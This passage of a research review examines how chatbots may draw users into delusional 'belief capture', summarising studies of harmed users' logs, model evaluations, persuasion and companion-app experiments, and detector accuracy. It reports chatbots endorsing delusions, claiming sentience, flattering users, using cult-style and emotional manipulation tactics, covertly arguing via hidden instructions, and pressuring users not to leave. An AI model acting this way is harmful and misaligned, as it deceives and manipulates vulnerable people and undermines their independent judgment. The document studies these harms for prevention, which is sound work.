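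Vulnerability was the factor most often severe, in about one conversation in 300. As each factor became more severe, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment generally rose. Among those conversations, signs of actual harm also became more common, and were most strongly linked to authority projection and attachment.

This study comes closer to testing a predictor than the study of harmed users does, because it includes conversations with and without each factor. The results fit the older research. Authority projection resembles the "deification" that Pierre and colleagues proposed as a red flag after treating Ms. A. The link between attachment and actual harm resembles the pattern in the religious converts, who became attached to a member before they accepted the doctrine.

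But a transcript read as a whole doesn't show whether a factor or the distortion came first. A user might trust the chatbot completely because it has just confirmed his theory, so his trust would be a result of the distortion. The same Claude model also rated both the factors and the distortion from the same text. If a conversation seemed disturbing overall, the model may have rated it high on everything, much as an angry former member might on a questionnaire about a group.

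The topic of conversation could also explain some of the link. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. People in crisis are more likely to write about relationships than software, so vulnerable users would have higher risk overall even if vulnerability made no difference within either topic. Comparing vulnerable and stable users who discussed the same topic would help separate the effects of topic and vulnerability.

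### Users approved of the flagged conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

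Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a message it had written for them. This is probably because someone who sends a disastrous text soon finds out it was a mistake, while someone who has come to believe he is a prophet sees no reason to complain. A company that relied on complaints to find belief capture would therefore miss many of the worst cases.

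The ratings also show how training could encourage the problem, since developers adjust models towards replies that people like, but the evidence for this is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program trained to score replies roughly as people would, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were, which suggests that the model did not strongly reward or reliably discourage them.

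People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation rather than one reply. A user might have liked the chatbot's warmth but disliked that it confirmed his fears. We also don't know how the same person would have rated a more sceptical answer.

### The missing comparison

None of these three studies compares harmed users with similar users who were not harmed. Moore et al. and Mehta et al. have long chat histories, but only from people who became deluded. Sharma et al. have ordinary conversations but can't track a user across them.

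Because Moore and colleagues have released their coding tool, a company could fairly easily apply it, as a first step, to the logs of heavy users who, as far as anyone knows, are well. This would show whether the 37.5% rate for grand significance among harmed users is unusual. The existing logs may also let researchers compare each person's earlier and later conversations. Eleven of the 19 histories are dated and span from about 11 months to nearly three years, so some probably include months of ordinary use. Researchers could check which codes became more frequent before the first delusional message.

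A stronger study would enrol heavy users before anything had gone wrong. At the start, it would record how isolated they were, how they slept and whether they had ever been psychotic, because a transcript may never mention these things. Clinicians who had not seen the chats would later assess who had developed a delusion. Coders who did not know who had been harmed would apply the same codes to everyone's chats.

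Suppose that 100,000 people took part and 100 of them became captured by a belief within a year. The researchers could match each of those 100 with four participants who had used the same model for about as many hours and on similar topics. They would then need to code only 500 logs rather than 100,000. They would read each captured user's log until just before the first sign of the belief, and read the four matched logs up to the same number of messages. Galanter's workshop study used a similar logic but had only about nine joiners.

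Companies already hold much of the necessary material. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, covering both harmful cases and borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would be especially valuable because they involve people who received many of the same messages and stayed well.

Following users as they chat raises an ethical problem. A researcher who saw early signs of belief capture in a participant would have to step in, which could prevent the outcome the study was meant to predict. Coding the logs only after the year ended would avoid this conflict, but the study would need another way to protect participants in the meantime.

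## Experiments on chatbots and on people

The harmed users' logs came mostly from one model, GPT-4o, and logs alone cannot show whether a chatbot's messages changed what anyone believed. Experiments can help with both problems. Researchers can give the same conversation to several chatbots and compare the replies. They can also randomly assign people to different chatbots, so that differences in how people change are unlikely to come from differences in who uses each chatbot.

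### Replaying harmful conversations to newer models

For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 of the 19 harmed users. They then tested 16 models on these excerpts. At each user message, the model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 scored for the behaviour under test. The next test continued from the original chatbot's reply rather than the new model's.

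Every model produced less delusional content than the original chatbots had. The rate was 86.2% for the original replies, 70.0% for Grok 4.20 and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But the researchers had deliberately picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model would probably produce less if rerun. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. About half of the fall from 86.2% to 15.6% can therefore occur without changing the model. A fairer measure of progress is the still large fall from 50.3% to 15.6%.

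The broad category "delusional content" covers endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and metaphysical themes, which also come up in harmless conversations about religion. Metaphysical themes account for about two thirds of GPT-5.4's 15.6%. The model endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the replies that the researchers scored for endorsement.

The table shows the behaviours closest to the patterns from the older literatures. For each row, the researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had shown that behaviour, so the figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

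| Behaviour (% of replies) | Original | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 97.9 | 88.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 81.8 | 45.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| Explains away counter-evidence | 22.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Claims a unique connection | 50.6 | 13.4 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
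| Endorses a delusion | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |

Praise fell much less than the other behaviours. GPT-5.4 still praised users in most of these replies but hardly ever endorsed a delusion, which is another reason to doubt that praise alone is a good indicator of risk. Grand significance and endorsement rose and fell together across these models, although the two codes overlap.

Models did not improve steadily with size, release date or reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a lower rate of delusional content (32.3%). The larger of two Qwen models had a rate 16 points higher than the smaller. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.6 points lower when it reasoned at length before replying, a difference that could be due to chance. In one example where reasoning did not help, a user told the larger Qwen model that she wanted to travel the world telling the story of its "inception".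 In its reasoning, the model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through her love. It then told her that this was the mission it was born for.

Longer conversations made GPT-5.4's replies worse, so companies that test only short exchanges will miss part of the problem. The researchers tested this effect on no other model. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm, after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%. Every extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of friendship, romance or a unique bond by about 6. These increases remained after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so the tendency to stay consistent, which Mehta and colleagues emphasised, may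 not fully explain why long conversations go wrong.

The extra text came from real conversations with older chatbots, though, and GPT-5.4 might never have reached such a point by itself. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and companies replace their models often.

### A month of growing suspicion

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested whether chatbots detect that a user is gradually becoming ill. They wrote 30 messages from an imaginary user, one for each day, and sent them to 15 models in late 2025. The user, who is stressed and sleeps badly, starts with a reasonable question about whether companies track his data. By day 6 he feels isolated and wonders whether someone is choosing his online content on purpose. On days 11 to 13 his suspicion extends to the people who could reassure him, as he asks whether algorithms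 have influenced his friends, then his colleagues, then his family.

Four psychology students rated each reply on a scale from 1 (the chatbot treats the question as ordinary) to 4 (the chatbot consistently treats the messages as possible signs of illness). Sterna and colleagues describe four types of response.

| Type | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Premature medical framing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Raised possible illness on day 3 and advised the user to stop talking to it |
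| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Raised it on days 7 and 14, but never advised a break from the chatbot |
| Late or unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Raised it between days 21 and 26 |
| Joining in the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never raised it in 30 days |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not appear in any of the four types. They first raised possible illness on days 5 and 6 respectively, advised a break from the chatbot on day 7, and held to the view that the user might be ill from about day 10. Sterna and colleagues criticise Haiku 4.5 for raising illness too soon, on day 3, but Opus 4.5 did so only two days later. By day 3 the user had said little more than that he lay awake thinking about surveillance through his devices, and most people who write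 that are not becoming psychotic. The researchers wrote no second script in which a healthy person worries about privacy for a month, so the test favours models that suspect illness early and can't measure how often a model would alarm someone who was well.

The four models that never recognised the problem offered more emotional support as the user got worse. This result is tentative because the students agreed poorly when they rated emotional support. Still, a chatbot could plausibly endanger a user by responding to distress with more warmth while never questioning the belief that causes it.

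Each model had only one conversation, and a second run might have placed some of them in a different group. The user also followed the script whatever the chatbot wrote, so even if a reply on day 5 advised him to call a friend, he still sent the scripted message for day 6. The experiment therefore measures whether chatbots recognise a growing delusion, but not whether recognising it would help the user.

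### The same model in an app and through an API

Researchers usually test a model through its API, an interface that lets other programs send it text. Most people use an app or a website, where the company can add hidden instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether this difference matters. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half through ChatGPT. Another model played a user with conspiracy beliefs, signs of mania or psychosis, or eccentric scientific theories. Two research assistants graded every reply.

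GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o behaved better through the API than the original chatbots had, but much of that difference arises because the test selected stretches of conversation where those chatbots had behaved badly. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the app is always safer or always less safe.

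Results also depend on when a model is tested. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. Two months later, the model offered under the same name showed more protective than harmful behaviour in the same scenarios, by a similar margin. Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who wants to know what a particular user read needs the transcript, because the model's name is a poor guide.

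Within ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, which supports the view that OpenAI had made progress. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. GPT-4o's referrals to help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the user got worse. A count for the whole conversation would not show this difference, because the two models made about the same number of referrals overall.

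### Chatbots with a goal

Ordinary chatbots usually lack a goal of the kind that a recruiter for a high-control group has. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that were given one. They wrote 472 harmful persuasion tasks, such as selling a dubious retirement plan, and assigned them to eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model played the target. The two exchanged short messages for up to 15 turns, and a judge model scored the persuader from 0 to 2 on each of 15 unethical tactics.

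Two of the tactics come from the literature on high-control groups. "Social isolation" means cutting the target off from friends and family. "Exploitative cult tactics" means overwhelming affection followed by isolation, control of information and lack of sleep. Most models accepted many of the harmful tasks. They relied mainly on deception and emotional appeals, and cult tactics were among the least common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted.

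The low score for cult tactics is not very reassuring, because a persuader can hardly lavish affection on someone, win their trust and then isolate them in 15 turns of one or two sentences each. The Unification Church did this over a dinner, a weekend and often several more weeks.

Liu and colleagues also found that the models used more unethical tactics when they knew the target's weaknesses. For example, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for emotional appeals against an emotionally sensitive target and 1.12 against a resilient one. But the instructions listed the tactics and told the persuader to choose among them based on the target's weaknesses, so the models were partly doing as they were told. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more emotional appeals to vulnerable targets even when the task was harmless, with its score rising from 1.29 to 1.77. The experiment shows that these models could apply a manipulator's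 methods on request. It gives no reason to think they would do so without a goal, and because the target was another model, it can't show that the methods would work on people.

### What happens when people say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Their makers want people to keep talking because that earns them money. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. It provides the closest evidence on pressure against leaving, which the study of harmed users' logs did not code for.

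Researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps, each after four exchanges in which GPT-4o played the user. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional means to try to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so building a companion on a language model does not make the behaviour unavoidable.

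The researchers then tested these replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They received a randomly assigned reply and could either leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Likelihood of quitting the app (0–100) |
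|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint kept them longest, apparently because it made them curious, and it did not make them want to quit the app. The two replies that sound most like a controlling partner or group kept people for less time than the hint did and put many of them off. Someone looking for manipulation in a transcript would immediately notice "I need you" but might overlook a hint like "one more thing", even though the hint had the larger effect.

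Even the hint extended chats by less than a minute and a half on average. Many people kept typing out of politeness or to object, and in a sample of those who stayed, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Lengthening the earlier chat from 5 to 15 minutes did not change how well the hint worked. But 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of appeals to guilt, which De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge might work better in a long or intimate relationship. A user who has spent months with a chatbot and fears that closing the chat will erase it could react very differently to "I need you".

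### Flattery, warmth and repeated contact

Chatbots can also affect a user's relationships with other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who discussed an interpersonal conflict with a chatbot. Talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted that model more than a less agreeable one, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again.

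The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and included less about how that person might see things. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, because it keeps users focused on their own side. If so, a chatbot can weaken a user's relationship with a sister by leaving out her side of a quarrel, without ever criticizing her. None of the 28 codes that researchers applied to the harmed users' logs would detect such an omission.

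Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people. Their results support this for ordinary quarrels, but deciding not to apologise is very different from being deluded. Participants also reported what they intended to do, not what they did, and it is sometimes wise to avoid the other person in a conflict.

A single conversation can't show whether such effects build up. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people through 20 daily sessions. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user by using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one tendency. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the chatbot seek closeness, a negative number made it keep its distance, and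 the size of the number set the dose. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional or political subjects and whether the chatbot personalised its replies.

The effects depended on both the dose of relationship-seeking and the number of sessions. Kirk and colleagues assigned the dose at random, so a difference between a warm and a distant chatbot can't come from lonelier users asking for warmer replies. The design could also show whether attachment grows steadily or levels off. But the study tested how a relationship-seeking chatbot affects people's preferences, and someone can grow fond of a chatbot without believing anything false.

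### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Some fears about chatbots assume that influence is strongest when it is slow and unnoticed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this idea with 3,160 American voters. Participants first used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks, giving them time to get used to it. The researchers then divided them at random.

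In one group, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instructions limited this to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

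The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The plausible range for the hidden arguments' effect on the vote is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

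One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to hear the arguments never heard one. This explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who heard an argument because of the hidden instructions, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Participants also partly noticed. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

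The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately and cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later. Some of the 21 points would probably have faded. In an earlier test on the same platform, participants had an assigned conversation about social media with a chatbot that was favourable to it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded at that rate, it would still have been about six times that of the hidden arguments.

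### Slow influence does not have to be hidden

These results are good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can transform people's opinions by dropping occasional hints. They are much weaker evidence about delusional spirals, which differ from this experiment in almost every relevant way. The experiment's chatbot dropped its hints in conversations about other subjects, and it argued against what people already thought. ChatGPT discussed Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery with him directly and at length, and agreed with him. In the harmed users' logs, chatbots gave the user or an idea grand significance in more than a third of their messages, far more often than the experiment's chatbot dropped hints.

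The persuasion in the experiment was slow, hidden and low in dose, which are three separate properties. The Unification Church also hid its religious purpose at first, but its recruiters did not rely on hints. The guests who became committed had far more contact with the group than the experiment's participants had with arguments about basic income. On this evidence, a long process may matter mainly because it allows many hours of concentrated conversation.

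A spiral that depends on long, open discussion of one idea should leave plenty of text for transcript readers to examine, unlike a campaign of rare hints. The experiment can't confirm this because none of its groups spent eight weeks openly discussing one idea with an agreeable chatbot.

An average can also hide a rare outcome. Suppose a chatbot caused belief capture in one user in 1,000 over eight weeks. Among the 1,422 people who were meant to hear the hidden arguments, that would be one or two cases, which would barely change the group's average opinion. Persuasion experiments are designed to detect small changes across many people, so they could miss delusional spirals, which seem to be large changes in a few.

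### Why researchers cannot induce a delusion

The most direct experiment would assign some people to a chatbot that encourages a delusion and others to one that does not, then count how many in each group became deluded. No researcher could do this ethically. A person with a delusion can lose a job, a marriage or their savings, and the delusion can lead to suicide or violence. The researchers also could not promise to reverse it. Ms. A, for example, recovered in hospital but became ill again three months later.

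Informed consent is also difficult, because participants would have to know that the chatbot might try to convince them of something false, and knowing this could protect them. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warned users were much less likely to spiral. If the researchers hid the purpose, participants could not consent to the risk they were taking.

Ethical safeguards would also change the result. Researchers would have to exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, who may be at the greatest risk, and stop at the first sign of a fixed belief. An experiment that used only healthy participants and ended early might find no delusions even if chatbots cause them in ordinary use. Hypnosis avoids some of these problems because the beliefs it produces are temporary, but temporary beliefs may work differently from delusions.

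Researchers could ethically test whether a less sycophantic chatbot reduces harm. They might randomly assign some heavy users of an existing chatbot to a less sycophantic version while the rest kept the usual one, so that nobody received a chatbot designed to be worse. The main obstacle is the number of people needed. If belief capture affected one user in 1,000 with the usual version and half as many with the less sycophantic one, the trial would need roughly 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a large company could easily run such a trial, and it would have to stop if the usual version proved clearly more harmful.

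### What attitudes, attachment and time can stand in for

Experimenters may not induce delusions, so they measure things that might lead to them. A good substitute measure should change when the risk of belief capture changes, but nobody has yet shown that any of the usual measures do.

Time spent is the easiest pattern to record and probably the weakest predictor of belief capture. A spiral takes time to develop, but the farewell experiments show that people can also keep chatting out of curiosity, politeness or annoyance. A measure of time also counts an extra hour spent fixing a spreadsheet the same as an hour spent on a supposed cosmic mission.

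Attachment has better support, from the religious converts and the Claude conversations. But in the harmed users' logs, romance was more clearly linked to long conversations than to delusions. An experiment that makes people fonder of a chatbot may therefore be of little use for predicting who will develop delusions.

Attitudes are closer to belief, but changing one's mind about basic income is ordinary and often reasonable. Experimenters could measure more directly whether people stop testing a belief against other sources. After participants discuss a harmless false claim with a chatbot, experimenters could offer them a free second opinion from an expert or another chatbot, then record who accepts it and whether it changes their minds. Afterward, they would tell all participants that the claim was false. A chatbot that made people less likely to accept the second opinion, or to listen to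 it, would be more worrying than one that only made them agree with the claim.

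## Turning the patterns into red flags

A red flag is an observable feature of a transcript that makes belief capture likely enough to justify a response. The six patterns are only candidates, because no study has compared captured users with similar users who stayed well. The table describes how each pattern might appear in a transcript and what could be mistaken for it. "Weak outside ties" has two rows because a user withdrawing and a chatbot encouraging withdrawal call for different responses. All the examples are invented.

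| Pattern | Who writes it | Example | One message or a trend? | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or severed outside ties | User | "I've stopped telling my wife about this." | Trend over weeks | Grief, a recent move, or a private nature |
| | Chatbot | "Your wife will only hold you back now." | One message | Advice to leave an abusive partner |
| Affection and praise | Chatbot | "I've missed you. Nobody thinks the way you do." | Trend | Encouraging a nervous student |
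| Claims of special significance | Chatbot | "People will date history from your paper." | One, if it concerns a real person | Fiction, a religious calling, or a real discovery |
| Dismissal of counter-evidence | Chatbot | "The test failed because they tampered with it." | One, if nothing supports the excuse | An instrument that really was faulty |
| Stepwise commitment | Both | "Let's write it down", and a month later, "Resign on Monday." | Trend | Starting a business |
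| Pressure against leaving | Chatbot | "If you log off, I may not be here tomorrow." | One message | Asking a suicidal user to wait for help |

The last look-alike resembles a real case. In one message that Moore and colleagues reviewed by hand, a chatbot begged a distressed user to "hold on just a little longer" and put down a knife. A rule against asking users to stay would have flagged that message.

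Fiction is harder to separate from delusion. The codebook by Moore and colleagues excludes stories, games, jokes and most role-play from its delusion codes, along with common beliefs such as astrology. But the same sentence can be a line of dialogue or a statement of belief, depending on what the writer means. Mehta and colleagues note that some of the harmed users' conversations seemed to begin as role-play and gradually turn into real belief, so someone who correctly judged such a chat to be fiction early on could be wrong later. It may help to look for the point where the story starts to affect the user's life, such as when a user who has been writing about a prophet tries to found a church.

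A real discovery poses a different problem, because praise for it may be deserved and a coder usually can't check the mathematics. The coder can still check whether the chatbot then advises the user to show the proof to a specialist and look for the weakest step, or helps draft a press release. Belief capture means no longer testing a belief against other sources, so how the user and chatbot treat such tests is probably more informative than how grand the claim is.

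Online grooming detection is a partial precedent for catching a process early. An adult who grooms a child online often builds trust and secrecy before making any sexual request, so a system that waits for the request may be too late. An early-warning system therefore has to be judged on how many messages pass before it raises the alarm, as well as on how often it is right. The same applies to stepwise commitment, where the final step is the easiest to spot but the least useful to detect. However, a platform can protect a child by blocking the adult, whereas in a delusional spiral the person at risk is also writing half of the conversation and may want it to continue.

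### Flags on the chatbot and flags on the user

Most rows of the table concern what the chatbot writes, so a company can act on them without deciding whether the user is ill. If a chatbot tells a user that it might die if they log off, the company can correct that behavior whether or not the user believed it. A false alarm does little harm, since a mathematician with a sound proof would get a slightly less enthusiastic reply.

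A flag on the user's state is more serious. It is a guess that someone is isolated, deluded or in danger, and the response might involve a stranger reading their private messages or contacting a relative. It therefore needs to be much more accurate before anyone acts on it.

Researchers can also use flags on conduct to compare chatbots rather than people, as Moore and colleagues did in *DelusionEval*. If the judge is too quick to see flattery, it will probably do so with every model, so the ranking may still be right despite errors that would be unacceptable in a judgment about one person. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe. The test covers only some harms, and it checks for bad replies without defining a good one.

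In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues go further and recommend that general-purpose chatbots never claim sentience or express romantic or platonic attachment to users. This rule requires no screening of users, but it would spoil some harmless fiction and companionship. Moore and colleagues accept this partly because one of the harmed users began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Rules on chatbot conduct would still not protect users whose beliefs grow with little encouragement, as Ms. A's did before her second hospital stay.

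### How reliably a model can code messages

Moore and colleagues checked their automated coding on 560 messages, 20 for each of the 28 codes. The model had flagged about half of them, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Three team members read each message without seeing the model's labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the team members scored 0.613 with one another. The model scored only slightly lower, 0.566, when compared with their majority decision, which it matched on 77.9% of the messages.

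Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a warning system would perform, though. The model was right on 87.1% of the randomly drawn messages, but always answering "no" would have been right on 91.1%, because the codes seldom applied. Even though the logs came from people who had been deluded, the human majority confirmed only 19 of the model's 49 flags on these messages.

The codes also differed greatly. The table shows those that matter most here.

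| Code | Agreement among people | Model's agreement with people | Model's flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.90 | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims sentience | 0.79 | 0.89 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection | 0.56 | 0.61 | 7 of 11 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 0.54 | 0.50 | 15 of 18 |
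| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 0.60 | 0.49 | 9 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 0.53 | 0.40 | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot gives grand significance | 0.17 | 0.24 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1 of 6 |
| Chatbot explains away counter-evidence | −0.07 | Not calculable | No flags |

Romance, sentience and loneliness tend to come with recognisable words, which may be why the model did well on them. Grand significance and the dismissal of counter-evidence are closer to what recruiters do, but even the human coders barely agreed on these. For example, the model and one of three human coders labelled a chatbot's gushing interpretation of a user's painting as grand significance, while the other two coders did not. Neither the model nor the human majority found any cases of dismissing counter-evidence among the 20 messages, so the model's 100% accuracy on that code doesn't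 show whether it would recognise a real case.

Each code was checked on only 20 messages, so small differences between the rows mean little. Mehta and colleagues may have relied on the same small check for the delusion labels they used to study influence. They report that 67% of the model's flags on user messages and 75% of its flags on chatbot messages were correct, which matches the 8 of 12 and 9 of 12 in the table.

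Human checking can correct some of these errors when there are few flags. Two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This was manageable for 19 people's chats, but it could not recover messages the model had missed, for example because a user had written about suicide in euphemisms.

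Both teams advise against some uses of their tools. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these users and do not distinguish delusional chats from others. They recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for filtering messages before people read them. Mehta and colleagues rule out using theirs for diagnosis, for deciding who needs care first, for screening populations or for automatic enforcement. They add that religious, culturally specific, fictional and joking messages may be especially easy to misread. Neither team tested its labels on healthy heavy users.

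### Asking a chatbot to detect a delusion

A company could also have the chatbot check for a delusion before each reply. *Lost in Delusion* tested this with 30 invented personas, based on features of 40 reported cases. A language model played each persona in conversations of 16 turns, in which the persona grew more distressed and eventually mentioned harming themselves or someone else. Each conversation had two versions, one with only the distress and one that added a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient or that God had chosen the persona.

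GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models in 53% to 61%. When asked to assess the user's distress, the weaker models recognised it almost as often with a delusion as without, but they were less likely to act on it when there was a delusion. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of its replies when there was no delusion and in 8.3% when there was one.

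The researchers then asked four of the models whether the user held a delusional belief.

| Model | Delusional messages missed | Distress-only messages wrongly flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 80% | 1% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 62% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21% | 3% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 11% | 0.86 |

The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of delusional messages that the model catches, and a perfect score is 1. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged most of the distressed users who had no delusion, but its score still looks respectable because delusional messages were common in this test. Delusional messages are rare among ordinary users, so the wrong flags would far outnumber the right ones there.

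One of its false alarms involved a persona whose mother was in hospital. She wanted to try burning sage and lavender oil instead of using the hospital's medication, and felt that the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. The model classified this as a spiritual delusion and questioned her about it. Her proposal to replace the medication gave a chatbot some reason for concern, but it could have raised the medical risk without treating a common kind of spiritual belief as an illness.

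Qwen3-30B scored highest at detecting delusions, yet it was one of the three smaller models that confirmed them most often when nobody asked the models to look for them. Evidently, a chatbot may be able to recognise a delusion and still confirm it.

### Why most flags on users would be wrong

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people it screens. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of messages contained such signs. OpenAI called its figures rough and said that its risk categories overlapped, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.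 NPR was still quoting the 0.07% estimate in August 2026.

The estimate doesn't measure the rate of belief capture, and it may leave out people like Allan Brooks, who had no reported psychosis. False positives could also inflate it. If it came from an automated classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users, the estimate would be 0.07% even if nobody was ill.

Suppose nevertheless that the estimate is right and 700 people in every million are affected. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 90% of them, or 630 people, but would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 999,300, or 49,965 people. Only about one in 80 of the people it flagged would be affected.

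The table compares this with a far more specific detector and with the error rates of two models from *Lost in Delusion*.

| Detector | Affected users found | Users wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 630 | 49,965 | 1.2% |
| Assumed: 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B: 79% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 553 | 29,979 | 1.8% |
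| Llama-3.3-70B: 84% sensitivity, 89% specificity | 588 | 109,923 | 0.5% |

The two models' rows are only illustrations, because their error rates come from simulated messages and the calculation assumes each user sent one message. More messages would mean more chances for a false flag. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy message in 1,000, and its errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 healthy messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

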